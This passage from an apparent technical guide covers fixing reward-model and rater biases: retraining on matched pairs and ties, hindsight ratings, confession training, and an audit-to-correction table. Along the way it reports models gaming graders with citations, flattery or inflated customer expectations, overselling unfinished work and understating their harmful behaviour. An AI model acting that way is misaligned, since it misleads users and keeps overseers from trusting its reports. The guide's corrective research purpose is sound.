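Scoring rules don't help with citations, concessions or jargon, because these cues don't state a probability. For these cues, a developer can retrain the reward model on matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, which adds an unwanted feature to the losing answer in a comparison, reduced the average gap between reward models' and people's preference for a feature from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. But it worsened the results for flattery and lists. The reward models had originally chosen answers with lists about as often as people did, but after retraining, their disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs.

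The design of the new pairs makes overcorrection likely. They have the feature only in the losing answer, and the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser with the feature))

This keeps falling as the reward for the feature falls, so it pushes that reward below zero, which penalizes the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed in ordinary comparisons, which limits the effect but evidently didn't prevent it.

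To make a cue worth nothing, a developer could add it to winners as often as to losers, and include pairs with identical content labelled as ties. If d is the difference in reward between the two answers, the loss for a tie is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

which is lowest when d is zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test this version, so a developer should try it on a small scale first.

Ties are appropriate only for cues that add nothing. A hedge should raise the reward for a wrong answer but not for a right one, so the training pairs for hedges need to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, as PPO-M's do. For citations, a useful pair has one answer that cites a source supporting its claim and another that cites an irrelevant source, with the first marked as better. A reward model that can't open the sources can't learn this distinction, and will at best learn to ignore citations.

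*RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for biases. It generates explanations of a reward model's choices, keeps those that seem unrelated to quality, adds the corresponding feature to losing answers, and retrains the reward model on the results. This could find cues that nobody thought to test. But the new pairs again have the feature only in the loser, so the method could overcorrect in the same way. If it wrongly judges hedging to be unrelated to quality, it could teach the reward model to penalise justified hedges. Removing a bias direction from the reward model's activations avoids retraining, but it works only when that direction is separate from answer quality.

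### Giving graders more to go on

Retraining the reward model doesn't help much if raters can't tell a good answer from a convincing one. Giving them the sources and more time might help, but the evidence for this is limited. In the experiments described earlier, people who could check answers often didn't, or still approved wrong ones. The corrected rerun of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment is more encouraging, but it gave the full story to both the policy and the grader, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the grader's access.

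Raters who are given access to a source probably also need a task that requires them to use it. The developer can ask them to copy out the sentence in the source that supports the main claim, or to do the sum themselves before reading the answer, instead of asking whether the answer is well supported. These tasks take longer and cost more per rating. A developer who can't afford them for every comparison could use them on a random sample to estimate how many wrong answers raters miss when they rate more quickly.

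Some answers are hard to judge until somebody acts on them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects ratings after showing the rater what happened next. Its main setting is a virtual shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where the customer decides whether to buy a product and then learns whether it has the feature they needed. A customer who rates the conversation before finding out is rating their own expectations, which the assistant can inflate. The assistant can't change whether a television has an 8K screen, so inflating expectations doesn't improve a rating given after the customer finds out.

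Two versions of Llama 3 8B were trained on ratings from a larger language model, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings made with hindsight. Then 200 people shopped with one version or the other. Utility was −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
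|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with the two assistants before they learned the outcome, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would not have shown the difference. The hindsight version also did better outside shopping, averaging 0.50 on a separate truthfulness benchmark, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate ratings.

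Simulating the outcomes avoided harming real customers but required a simulator with the relevant facts. Those are easy to supply for a shop with a table of product features, but Liang and colleagues note that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a developer should check that the model hasn't started to discourage good purchases.

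Ratings given in hindsight can mislead when the right answer is a probability. Of every hundred people correctly told they have a 9% chance of having a disease, about nine will have it, and those nine may rate the answer badly. Someone wrongly told 90% who turns out to be ill may rate that answer highly. Over many patients, the 9% answer would get the better score under a scoring rule, but a single patient might rate either answer higher. For such questions, the developer should score the stated probability against the outcome instead of asking for a rating.

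When no outcome is available, an opponent can point out errors to the grader, as long as the developer also checks the opponent for false accusations.

### Training models to confess

A model may be able to report a fault in its answer that the grader can't find. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model did the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. The rewards must be separate because training would discourage a model from admitting that it skipped a step if the admission lowered the answer's score.

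Confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so in theory it could make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this risk by putting the honest reviewer in a small add-on that is inactive while the model writes its main answer.

False confessions are a bigger concern. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20% of relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates varied greatly with the question, and a control model with no planted fault gave a specific, sinister confession that mostly followed the question's wording.

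Even at a modest rate, false confessions can outnumber true ones. Suppose 5 answers in 100 have a serious fault, and the model confesses to a fault in 90% of the faulty answers and 18% of the sound ones. That gives 4.5 true confessions and 17.1 false ones, so only about one confession in five is true. The disease test in the first section has the same problem and the same remedy, which is to confirm each positive with another check.

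A developer should ask a model about particular answers instead of its general habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models read a description of a situation and predicted their own behaviour, their predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. It is easier for a model to confess to problems in finished work, since it can reread that work. The models Greenblatt studied, for instance, often admitted when asked that a task was incomplete.

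The grader of confessions can also start to reward tone. "I may not have been as thorough as I could have been" sounds candid but admits no specific fault. To prevent this, the grader should give credit only for specific faults that somebody can verify, such as "I didn't run the last three tests", and should penalize invented ones.

### From test result to correction

The table starts from what an audit found. Where two rows apply, the developer should usually begin with the cheaper correction.

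| Test result | Correction to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges don't track errors, and an answer key exists | Scoring-rule reward | Poor calibration on new subjects |
| Hedges don't track the model's consistency, and no answer key exists | A prompt, then fine-tuning on matched hedges | Confident errors remain |
| Hedges don't track errors, and retraining is impossible | Rewriting answers with calibrated hedges | Cost of repeated sampling |
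| Reward model penalises doubt on wrong answers | PPO-M, or removing the hedging direction | Lower confidence everywhere |
| Reward model likes a cue more than people do | Matched pairs, including ties | A penalty where the cue is useful |
| Raters favour a cue only when they can't check | Sources, time and a required check, or hindsight ratings | Raters skip the check |
| Raters favour a cue even when they can check | New guidelines, with ties for equal content | Removing something readers value |
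| Verdicts soften when the model is courteous | Fixing the verdict before the tone | Wrong verdicts stay wrong |
| Reports oversell unfinished work | Confession training | False or vague confessions |

It is best to make one correction at a time. A developer who makes several at once, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update, won't know which to undo.

After each correction, the auditor should repeat the test that revealed the fault, using new questions and at least one subject that the correction didn't cover. The auditor should report accuracy, and report hedges separately for right and wrong answers. A fall in calibration error isn't enough, as PPO-C's results show, because the model may only have become less confident about everything.

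The auditor should then check whether the fault has returned in another form. A model that can no longer earn reward with citations may write "experts agree" more often, and one that has stopped hedging may have become vague. The auditor should also repeat the blind before-and-after comparison with raters who had no part in the correction, and read a hundred answers in full.

If the earlier tests suggested that the model aims at its grader, the auditor also needs to repeat the experiment with opposite beliefs.
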